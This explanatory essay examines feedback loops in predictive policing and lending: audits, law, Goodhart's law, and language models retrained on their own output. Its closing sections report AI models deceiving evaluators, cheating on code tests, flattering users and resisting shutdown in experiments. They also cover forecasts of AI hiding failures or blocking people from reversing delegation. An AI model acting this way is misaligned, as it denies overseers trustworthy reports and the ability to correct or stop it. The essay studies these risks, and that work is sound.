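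An exploratory patrol also takes an officer away from somewhere else. By Jabri's estimate, removing 1,000 predicted boxes from officers' maps would lead to about three more serious crimes in those boxes. Any crimes the same officers prevented elsewhere would offset that increase.

The department would learn slowly from exploratory patrols. Suppose that officers in quiet areas discover one incident per 1,000 visits. To estimate that rate to within a fifth, they would need about 96 incidents, or 96,000 visits. At six minutes each, those visits would take 9,600 hours and yield only a single average for all the quiet areas. A lender, by contrast, eventually learns from each exploratory loan whether the borrower repays.

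The law also leaves lenders more room to explore than police. In the United States, a lender may not discriminate by race or sex when approving loans, and for most mortgages it must first reasonably judge that the borrower can repay. The repayment rule would prevent many random approvals of home loans, but lenders have more freedom with small personal loans. Police may choose at random which public streets to patrol, but in 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that they may not stop individual drivers at random to check their licences.

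### Victim surveys instead of extra patrols

For crimes with victims, a survey can supply much of the information that exploration would. People take part voluntarily, and the forecast does not affect whom the interviewers call. A survey can also help separate crimes that police discover from those that residents report.

Suppose a survey implies that a district had 1,000 burglaries and that victims reported 400 of them. If the police have 520 on record, the extra 120 must come from officers, witnesses or errors in either count. If officers discovered them all, they found a fifth of the 600 burglaries that victims did not report. A department could repeat this comparison every year and check whether the extra records grow fastest in the districts where the software sends officers.

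Small samples limit the method. The Bogotá survey reached about 10,000 people in 19 districts, or roughly 530 per district if spread evenly. In a district where 12% had been victims, only about 63 people could say whether they had told the police. If 15% of them had, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 24%. A department that divided its crime reports by this rate to estimate total crime would get a figure four times as high with 6% as with 24%. Surveys are therefore more useful for checking whole districts than for correcting a map of 500-foot squares.

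They also miss drug possession and other offences without a victim, and health surveys like the one used in the Oakland simulation only partly fill the gap. Exploration is most useful for these offences, but extra patrols to find them are also the hardest to justify to the people they affect.

Lenders have no equivalent of a victim survey. They can check whether a refused applicant repaid other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did for mortgages, but that only roughly indicates whether the applicant would have repaid the refused loan.

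### Who has explored on purpose?

At least two lenders have made loans they would normally have refused. The South African company gave marginal applicants a second look, and Monedo made the random loans that Kozodoi and colleagues used in their tests. At its usual approval rates, Monedo would have refused roughly 1,200 to 1,600 of those 1,967 loans. The whole sample is large enough to estimate its 66% default rate to within about two points, so a commercial lender has paid for roughly the precision in the cost example.

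None of the American police trials sent officers to places chosen at random from the whole city. The random draw in Los Angeles only decided between two maps, both showing places where the software or the analyst had predicted crime. A promotional overview of HunchLab, the software in the Philadelphia trial, describes ranking areas by risk and selecting as many of the riskiest as the available officers can patrol. Under that rule, an area left out because its forecast is mistakenly low gets no visit that could correct the forecast.

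The railway trial in south-west England came closer to exploration because it assigned extra patrols to stations at random. But it was designed to measure deterrence, and no forecasting system used the results to correct its map.

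## Outside audits and legal rules

An outside audit examines a system using people who neither built it nor run it. Few police departments or lenders deliberately patrol places or lend to people their systems would pass over, so outsiders checking for a feedback loop usually have to work with the records the owners kept. Inspectors in Los Angeles and Chicago have audited police forecasts, and a law firm monitored the online lender Upstart for three years. None of them measured a feedback loop, though each found part of one.

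### How a system in a loop passes an audit

Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug possession, and police learn of it only by finding it. If 80% of the old records come from the first district, the software sends 80 of every 100 patrol hours there. Officers find one offence every two hours in either district, which produces 40 records in the first and 10 in the second. An auditor who compares the software's forecast with the new records will find a perfect match every month, even though possession is equally common in both districts.

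Patrol logs would reveal the error, because officers found offences at the same rate in each district, half an offence per hour of patrol. A health survey showing equal drug use in the two districts would also reveal it.

An audit of a lender can fail in the same way. In the earlier 20-loan example, the lender refused a group that would have repaid 93% of its loans. An auditor who checks predictions against the loans the lender made may find no error, because nobody in that group received a loan.

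| What an auditor needs | In policing | In lending |
|---|---|---|
| What the system recommended | Dated maps for every shift | Scores for all applicants, including those refused |
| What people then did | Times and places of patrols | Loans offered and accepted, with their terms |
| Where each record came from | Whether a victim, a witness or an officer reported it | Whether the loan was an ordinary approval, an override or a test |
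| Outcomes gathered independently | Victim or health surveys | Repayment by people the model would have refused |

Even complete logs would not record all of the software's influence. At the National Academies workshop on police use of forecasts, the law professor Elizabeth Joh described an officer who concentrates on an area because she remembers earlier predictions for it. Her patrol would look like her own idea because the software had not recommended the area that day. Another speaker, Charlotte Gill, warned that a good programme can look worse in police records if it leads residents to report more crime.

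### Los Angeles: two logs that disagreed

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) examined PredPol and a programme called LASER. The department had two logs of the time officers spent in PredPol boxes. One relied on officers to enter a code when they arrived and left, and the other tracked their cars automatically.

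| Area | Hours in boxes, officers' codes | Hours in boxes, car tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Devonshire | 3,877 | 901 |
| Harbor | 9 | 373 |

Devonshire's boxes got 431 times as much patrol as Harbor's according to the officers' codes, but only 2.4 times as much according to the tracking data. The urn correction adjusts discovered incidents for the amount of patrol, so with logs like these its result would depend almost entirely on which log the analyst used.

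The tracking data also had faults. In January 2019 they showed 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes, but the two boxes with the most logged time both contained police buildings. Five visits were recorded as lasting more than ten hours, although activity logs showed that the officers were elsewhere for much of that time. Because the tracking data and activity logs disagreed so much, the inspector general did not compare patrols with crime by area or by quarter, and could not tell whether PredPol reduced crime.

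The scoring rules of Los Angeles's LASER programme could create a more direct feedback loop than PredPol, which the city used only to forecast thefts of and from vehicles. People received points for factors such as gang membership and violent crime, plus one point for each "quality" contact with police in the past two years, meaning one recorded on an interview card that mentioned a gun. The 12 people with the most points in each area went on a list, and officers received bulletins about them, which the programme described as a tool for proactive police work. A contact could therefore add a point, which could lead to another contact. Some people had more than 20 points from contacts alone, as many as four arrests for violent crime would earn under the 2017 rules.

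This loop was probably weak for most people on the list. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General found that most had little or no contact with police, and that officers often looked for them without success. The database seldom showed whether the programme had led to a stop or an arrest.

Police Magazine (2019) reported that the department responded to the audit by proposing to stop counting contacts and gang membership, and that a month after the audit the police chief planned to scrap the list. In October the department also announced changes to its use of PredPol, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). The inspector general had asked for consistent logs, regular public reports and independent evaluations, but not for a test of whether patrols were shaping the forecasts.

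### Chicago: scores that stood still

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) covers the Strategic Subject List and its successor. It appeared in January, about three months after the police had shut the programme down. It explains that everyone arrested in the previous four years got a score, whatever the offence. Someone who had been shot but never arrested got none, although the scores were supposed to predict who would be involved in a shooting. An auditor who checked only people with scores would miss these victims, much as a lender's auditor misses refused applicants.

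The audit confirms two links of a feedback loop, from arrests to scores and from scores to police visits. It also reports that a person who had received a warning could face harsher charges after a later arrest. It does not examine whether the extra attention led to more arrests and so to higher scores.

The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so a new arrest in those years could not raise anyone's score. An auditor looking for rising scores would have found none, but only because the department had neglected the system. New arrests could count again once the successor model started.

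The outside evaluation was also out of date. When RAND published its study of the first version, the police announced that they were already using the fifth. Nobody evaluated versions two to five. In August 2019 the department still did not have a copy of the algorithm, which belonged to the university team that had built it.

### Upstart: three years inside a lending model

Upstart uses machine learning and unconventional data, including borrowers' education, to approve and price consumer loans for banks and investors. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, warned that using education data could lead to discrimination. Upstart and the two groups agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

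Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third of four reports, found that the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. The monitor treated any ratio below 90% as a reason to look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a model that narrows the gap and still meets the lender's business needs. It focused on two candidate models. The error scores in the table come from Upstart's confidential measure of how well a model predicts default and early repayment.

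| Candidate | Increase in error | Change in loans accepted | Change in investors' expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 4.8 points | +3.7% | −3.6% |
| Model 4 | 15.3 points | +10.5% | −12.2% |

The average error of Upstart's existing model was uncertain by about 10 points. Relman Colfax, the monitor, reasoned that Upstart had accepted this uncertainty when it adopted the model, so an alternative whose average error was within 10 points of the existing model's would serve the business about as well. Model 2 met this standard, unlike Model 4, but Upstart had replaced its existing model before the monitor finished. The monitor therefore recommended the method for future models instead of Model 2.

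Upstart rejected this standard and instead measures the difference between two models on the same samples of loans. If one model is five points worse on almost every sample, the difference is real, even if both models' errors vary by more than that from sample to sample.

Upstart's method is better for finding out whether a difference exists. The monitor was asking whether the difference was large enough to matter to the business, and one of its tests suggests that such differences may be too small to matter. An alternative that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period was only 0.4 points worse on later loans, although the monitor had used some later data to choose the alternative's inputs.

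Both standards can lead to odd results. The monitor's standard requires a lender that is less certain about its model to accept a larger loss of accuracy. Upstart's could allow a lender with enough data to reject the alternative over a trivial difference. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report, warns that such a strict rule could turn elaborate testing into "window-dressing". Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's other recommendations, but the two sides never agreed on this one.

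Their argument was about errors on loans Upstart had already approved. A footnote in the 2022 report acknowledges the problem of selective labels and adds that past wrongful refusals weaken both the existing model and the alternatives. The monitor considered it impractical to adjust for these refusals.

The profit estimates depend even more on the existing model, because they assume that its predictions are true. If Model 2 approved a good applicant whom the existing model wrongly rated a bad risk, the calculation would count the loan as a loss. Relman Colfax called this a serious limitation and found signs that the existing model overpredicted default, so the true cost of Model 2 may be lower than 3.6%. Making a few hundred exploratory loans to refused applicants might have settled more of the dispute than measuring error better on approved applicants.

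### How long must a lender search?

Training a model usually involves some randomness, so a lender can train the same kind of model twice and get similar accuracy but different gaps between groups. The lender could keep training models in the hope of finding a fairer one. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) worked out when a lender can reasonably stop searching.

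Let $c$ be the cost of training one more model and $b$ the value of closing the whole approval gap, from 100 percentage points to zero. The lender can stop once the expected reduction in the gap from one more model is at most

$$\gamma=\frac{c}{b}$$

If a training run costs $1,000 and the lender values each percentage point at $100,000, then $b$ is $10 million and the lender can stop when it expects another run to gain less than a hundredth of a point.

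The lender does not know in advance how much the models vary, but the search provides evidence. After 100 models from the same random process, the chance that the next one beats them all is on average 1 in 101, since each of the 101 is equally likely to be the best. Hays and colleagues' rule also accounts for how large an improvement could be. It gives an upper limit on the expected gain that holds with high probability even though the lender decides during the search when to stop. The lender could show this limit to a court as evidence that it had searched enough.

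In tests on public credit and housing data, the expected gain from another model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases was tiny after fewer than ten. A thorough search of this kind may therefore require relatively few models.

The guarantee covers only repeated use of one training procedure on one set of data. Hays and colleagues assume that every candidate model meets the lender's business needs, which a lender would normally check with an accuracy threshold. If the lender measures accuracy only on approved loans, it may discard a model that would have done well on the people it refused. The guarantee would still be correct, but it would not cover what the lender could achieve if it also had outcomes for those people.

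### The case against relying on audits

One objection is that auditors see only what the owner lets them see. Upstart opened its model voluntarily, and the monitor, Relman Colfax, suspects that many other companies would not have. The public reports still omit many test results to protect commercial secrets. Journalists could study PredPol's forecasts on a large scale only because the company had left them unprotected online. Governments could reduce this problem. Relman Colfax proposed that bank regulators, who already have access, routinely review lenders' tests and publish what they learn, and that researchers be allowed to study confidential data in secure facilities.

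An auditor may also go easy on a company whose cooperation or future business it needs. The Upstart agreement reduced this risk by letting the company's critics help choose the monitor. But the monitor, though independent, could not enforce its advice. Upstart declined the recommendation that the monitor considered critical, and the final report made the disagreement public.

For feedback loops, the most important objection to audits is that each one captures a single moment of a changing process. Upstart and the Chicago police both changed their models faster than outsiders could evaluate them. In response, the monitor recommended a repeatable procedure for every new version, and Upstart strengthened the tests it runs before each update. Dated records of recommendations and decisions would also let an auditor reconstruct how a system had changed.

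Repeated audits can still miss a feedback loop that has settled at a wrong value. In the two-district example, the patrol split stays at 80 to 20, so an auditor who returned every year would see no change and no forecasting error. To detect such a loop, the auditor needs patrol logs or independent data on outcomes.

### What the European Union requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to mitigate any such feedback loops. Article 10 requires developers to check their data for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs.

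The EU AI Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. The duties for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies that law as Regulation 2026/1744. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027, and the law firm Paul, Weiss names credit scoring among the uses to which that date applies.

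The rules do not explicitly require a test for feedback, though they come close. A lender that retrains its model once a year and releases the result as a new version might argue that the model does not "continue to learn", which would exempt it from that part of Article 15. Article 10 would still apply, but a developer could examine its data without lending to any refused applicants. The Act also lets developers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance without an outside auditor.

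Other parts of the Act would help an auditor. High-risk systems must keep automatic logs, and authorities can demand documents and data. The 2026 amendment also widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, as Orrick notes. That could make it easier to compare groups of applicants, though auditors still could not tell whether refused applicants would have repaid.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or an assessment of personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. Police could argue that a score built on past arrests is more than profiling, so the ban might not cover every list like Chicago's. It does not cover maps that rank places, because they make no prediction about an individual, and the Act's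 list of high-risk police uses does not include them either. The software in the urn model would therefore not be subject to the rules on feedback that will apply to credit scoring.

### What American law requires

The main American fair-lending laws are the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act. Both prohibit intentional discrimination. In 2024 Relman Colfax described a further test for disparate impact, which means harm to a protected group that a lender need not have intended:

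1. Does the model disproportionately harm a protected group?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. Could a less discriminatory model also serve that need?

None of these steps requires a lender to find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It is also unsettled how much a lender must spend on the search for an alternative. Hays and colleagues point out that the federal housing department said in 2020 that firms need not bear "materially greater costs", and in 2023 that some extra cost does not rule out an alternative.

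Federal enforcement has since weakened. In April 2025, the president ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. That July, the regulator of national banks stopped examining them for disparate impact, and in November the CFPB proposed a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. The monitor's account describes the law before these changes, and lenders that do not search for alternatives now have less reason to fear a federal case. Agencies alone cannot end disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Act allows them.

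Constitutional law puts little pressure on police departments to test their forecasts. Police need "reasonable suspicion" to stop someone, a flexible standard that lets them combine many kinds of information. Joh told the National Academies workshop that courts will probably treat a forecast as one more piece of that information. She added that regulators weigh the costs and benefits of a new drug before its release, but that usually nobody does this for police technology.

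Another speaker, Renée Cummings, called for audits before such tools are used on people. At that stage, an auditor could check which records the software will use and whether the department logs patrols and the source of each report. To see how patrols prompted by the software change those records, the auditor would have to return after the patrols had begun.

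## What the two cases say about correcting AI systems that optimize a proxy

Police forecasts use recorded crime as a stand-in for actual crime, and lenders use repayment on approved loans as one for how all applicants would repay. Developers also train general-purpose AI systems on measurable substitutes for what people want, such as whether users like an answer. Some researchers fear that powerful systems will pursue these substitutes until they do serious harm, while others expect people to notice the failures and fix them. Policing and lending offer a small test of that second view, because people have had more than a decade to notice what goes wrong.

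### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* uses a mathematical model to work out when optimizing a proxy does harm. In the model, people care about several things, but the proxy measures only some of them. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one thing means less of another. Maximizing the proxy then drives everything unmeasured down to its lowest possible level, because any resources still used there could have raised the proxy.

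In one of Neth's examples, two things, $x$ and $y$, matter equally, and resources allow only combinations where $2^x+2^y\le 20$. The proxy measures only $x$. Starting from $x=y=3$, an optimizer can raise $x$ to about 3.6 without lowering $y$, which raises the total from 6 to about 6.6. Raising $x$ any further requires lowering $y$. The optimizer ends with $x$ at about 4.25 and $y$ at zero, so the total is lower than at the start. If it had started from $x=y=2$, the same end point would have been a slight improvement, so the harm depends on how much of the unmeasured thing people had at the start.

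*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that learn from rewards. For these systems, Goodhart's law predicts that optimizing an imperfect reward beyond a critical point makes performance on the real goal worse.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano turns the idea into a forecast, arguing that machine learning will widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. He contrasts reducing reported crimes with preventing crime, and imagines law enforcement that lowers complaints and makes people feel safer, eventually by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints.

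Police have manipulated crime records without AI. In New York, some supervisors under pressure over serious crime figures persuaded victims not to file complaints. PredPol's formula had no target for recorded crime and no way to persuade victims, but the patrols it recommended could still change the records. Feedback can therefore distort a proxy even when nobody is trying to raise or lower it.

### States that reshaped what they counted

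Governments had this problem long before computers. James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how states made people and land "legible", meaning easy for a distant official to identify and count. A map of taxable landowners, for example, helps create the system of ownership it depicts, because the state gives the map's categories the force of law.

Scott, a political scientist, gives a neater example in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for Cato Unbound. From the late 1790s until 1917, France taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from outside to estimate a house's size. Peasants responded by building houses with fewer openings. Officials measured the lost revenue and could recover it by raising the tax on each opening, without addressing the damage to rural people's health, which lasted for more than a century.

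His main case is forestry. In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony began to estimate how much timber a forest would yield. They then replanted forests with a single species in straight rows, which were easier to count and manage. Yields were steady and costs low for nearly a century. Growth later fell steeply, because the new forests had used up soil that the old ones had built. An inspector who checked only the timber yield would have found nothing wrong for decades.

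Scott considers such simplification vital to modern welfare and not harmful in itself. He argues that the worst disasters also required overconfident planners, an authoritarian state that imposed their plans and a society too weak to resist. Levy (2010) adds that planners who reshape society to make it easier to know often learn much of what they need. In other replies published by Cato Unbound, Donald Boudreaux points out that standardized information lets strangers work together over long distances, and Brad DeLong points out that a state cannot protect people it cannot see.

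Credit files let a bank lend to someone it has never met, but people also rearrange their finances to make their files look better. Some borrowers in St. Louis did this by taking out credit-builder loans and ended up worse off.

### The reply that people revise their proxies

The mathematician George Dantzig used an early computer to work out his ideal diet. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet. The proxy failed badly but did no harm, because the mistakes were obvious before he ate anything.

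Some researchers think AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, is also making progress as failures come to light. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak writes that "as models become more capable, they are also more aligned" on several measures. He adds that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes.

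Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) has the subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable", though Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him as saying, "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved." Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, lists several models that misbehaved, including one that often deceived people in evaluations and another that cheated on tests of its code. Passing those tests was a proxy for writing code that works, and researchers noticed when the model did the first without the second.

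The two camps disagree less about today's systems than their titles suggest. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". Christiano expects people to keep improving proxies successfully "for a while". He thinks the task will then become too complex for human reasoning, and people will hand it to systems that also learn by trial and error. He expects those systems to pursue some other easily measured goal.

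Neth examines the reply formally. An earlier proof shows that constantly updating a proxy can lead to the best possible outcome if its designers know at every step how much each thing matters. Neth objects that designers who could measure all that would hardly need a proxy. A more modest plan is to optimize for a while, stop when things get worse and build a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether things are improving, but even that can be hard to get when the harm is delayed or has several possible causes. Dantzig could tell at once that things had gone wrong, but the foresters relied on yields that were misleading for most of a century.

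### Where the new data come from

In the earlier two-district example, police find four times as many drug offences in one district only because they patrol it four times as much. Replacing the forecasting formula will not fix this if the new one also ranks districts by the offences officers found. Fresher data will not help either, because the same patrols produced them. Some revisions would even make the problem worse. In the urn model, for example, shortening the training window speeds up the loop.

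Either a health survey or patrol logs would correct for the distortion in police records. The survey doesn't use those records. The logs come from inside the department, but they show how patrols produced the records, which is enough to undo the distortion as long as officers visit both districts.

A lender with a strict cut-off needs evidence about the people it refused, whether from test loans, another lender's records or some other source. It has no equivalent of the patrol log, and replacing its model would not provide that evidence.

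Revising a proxy helps only if the system's owner gets some new evidence that the proxy didn't influence, or can work out how the proxy shaped the existing evidence. For burglary, victims' reports supply much of this independent evidence without anyone having planned it.

### Two readings of the record

Loops like these may be hard to correct because the systems do well by their own measures. The department's forecast matches its new records every month. In Scarone's tests on past loans, the lender that trained on its own guesses had the highest accuracy. The best real-world evidence is the South African loan company, which did well for years while turning away profitable customers.

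One reason for optimism is that outsiders saw the danger early. Harcourt described the ratchet before PredPol existed, and Ensign and colleagues published a model of the loop and a way to correct it in 2017. Journalists, inspectors and protesters put pressure on police departments, and several dropped the software. Nobody has traced a complete loop in a deployed system, so this pressure came before anyone had shown that a loop was doing serious harm. American cities did not meet one of Scott's conditions for disaster, a society unable to resist.

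However, the withdrawals are weaker evidence for the optimist than they seem. The departments that explained them mostly cited money or a lack of benefit, not feedback. People got rid of a system they distrusted without finding out whether it had the fault its critics described. This kind of correction is useful and takes much less work than a diagnosis, but it could remove a good system as easily as a bad one. It also leaves the proxy in place if officers go back to ordinary maps of past crime.

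The pessimist's evidence is also incomplete, because it shows that a system's owner can fail to notice a feedback loop, but not that unnoticed loops grow. Most of the measured effects were slow or limited, and people have time to find a wrong estimate if the error stays the same size.

### Language models trained on their own output

Training language models now also creates a feedback loop, because the text developers collect increasingly includes text that earlier models wrote. Two studies from 2026 tested what happens when this cycle repeats.

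Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity. They then repeatedly trained a new model on text written by the previous one. In the main version, every new model started from the same original, so only the text carried the trait forward. The trait usually held steady or faded. When the models wrote free-form documents, it grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth was also sensitive to small changes in training. In one setting, the optimistic trait grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples but almost vanished when it had learned from 26.

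Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour one over the other, gave a different result. Roe and colleagues always marked the latest model's answer as better than the original model's, and they kept training the same model from round to round. Traits then grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The sentences became very short, but the AI model that graded the answers still rated them as fairly coherent. Restarting from the original model each round removed nearly all of this growth.

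In the terms used for bounded loops, copying text carries over at most about the whole trait, while continual preference training adds a new push every round. The researchers supplied that push themselves, so the study does not show that real users would. They think users could plausibly push models toward flattery, because people may consistently prefer answers that agree with them. They also used small training sets and two families of models, so larger systems might behave differently.

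Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied a bias that models already have. They trained a very small model on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 occupations. They then had it complete biographies from their opening words and trained it on the results for five rounds. The bias score in the table measures how much the model's success at picking the right occupation differs between men's and women's biographies. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

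| | Perplexity | Bias score | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| After human text only | 16.1 | 13.2 | 42% |
| Same model, round 1 | 13.6 | 15.8 | 42% |
| Same model, round 5 | 10.6 | 19.4 | 32% |
| Restarted each round, round 1 | 16.1 | 17.5 | 42% |
| Restarted each round, round 5 | 15.6 | 17.9 | 39% |

Bias rose while perplexity improved, but Proskurina and colleagues measured perplexity on each round's own training data, most of which the model had written by then. A model that gets better at predicting its own writing resembles a lender that gets better at predicting its own approved loans. The knowledge and bias tests used material from outside the loop, and scores on both eventually worsened. The bias scores worsened first, which would make them a useful early warning if the result holds for larger models.

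Restarting weakened the effect here but didn't remove it. The bias score jumped in the first round and ended near that higher level, which looks more like a bounded loop than a runaway one. It also swung by as much as four points between rounds, so small differences in the table mean little. In another version, where the model wrote whole biographies after seeing a few examples, bias rose to 18.8 and then fell almost to its starting level as the model's general knowledge dropped to the level of guessing.

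The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Text written by a model can pass on a distortion, but repeated copying does not reliably amplify it. A clean starting point limits the damage, much as residents' reports do in the urn model, but a developer has one only if it has kept an older model or human text that the loop has not affected.

### How far the analogy goes

Some AI systems have better independent checks than any police department, because a programmer can run the code a model wrote and a proof checker can test its mathematics. Advice is harder to check. In Christiano's example, it is easy to measure whether a system persuaded Bob to vote for Alice, but hard to measure whether it helped him work out if he should. Once the system has changed Bob's mind, his satisfaction with its advice is no longer independent evidence. Neth sees this problem in today's language models,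 which learn to flatter and deceive because users like the results.

Speed matters most for feedback loops that run away. Los Angeles dropped PredPol four years after Lum and Isaac published their Oakland simulation. Over four years, an error that grows by 1% each round would grow by about 4% if a round takes a year, but to almost eight times its original size if a round takes a week. A faster bounded loop would reach its limit sooner, but the limit would be no higher. The loop in Jabri's jurisdiction seems to have been slow, so critics of policing software had more time than critics of a faster system might have.

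Wide use of a single AI model can make its errors harder to correct in some ways and easier in others. Researchers could compare boxes that officers received with boxes they did not, and an applicant whom one lender refused could try another. If most people relied on a few similar AI models, there would be fewer such comparisons and second chances. As Neth notes, a proxy that fails across the whole planet also does far more harm than one that fails for a single person. But a company that runs one model for everybody can correct it for everybody at once, whereas dozens of police departments each had to decide separately what to do about PredPol.

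The analogy with AI systems is weakest on whether a system can influence the people who oversee it. PredPol's formula could not influence the people inspecting it, though the company could and did defend it. A language model talks to its users and may help write the tests its developers rely on. The plan to stop a system when things get worse also assumes that the system will not resist being switched off. Neth cites some evidence that current models do resist in experiments, but it is unclear how much of that behaviour is role-play.

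In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, Christiano described a related problem in which people delegate their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. He argued that people would then have no other way to get the work done, and that the system could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. Nothing in policing or lending resembles this, since the Los Angeles police, for example, could stop using PredPol and continue patrolling.
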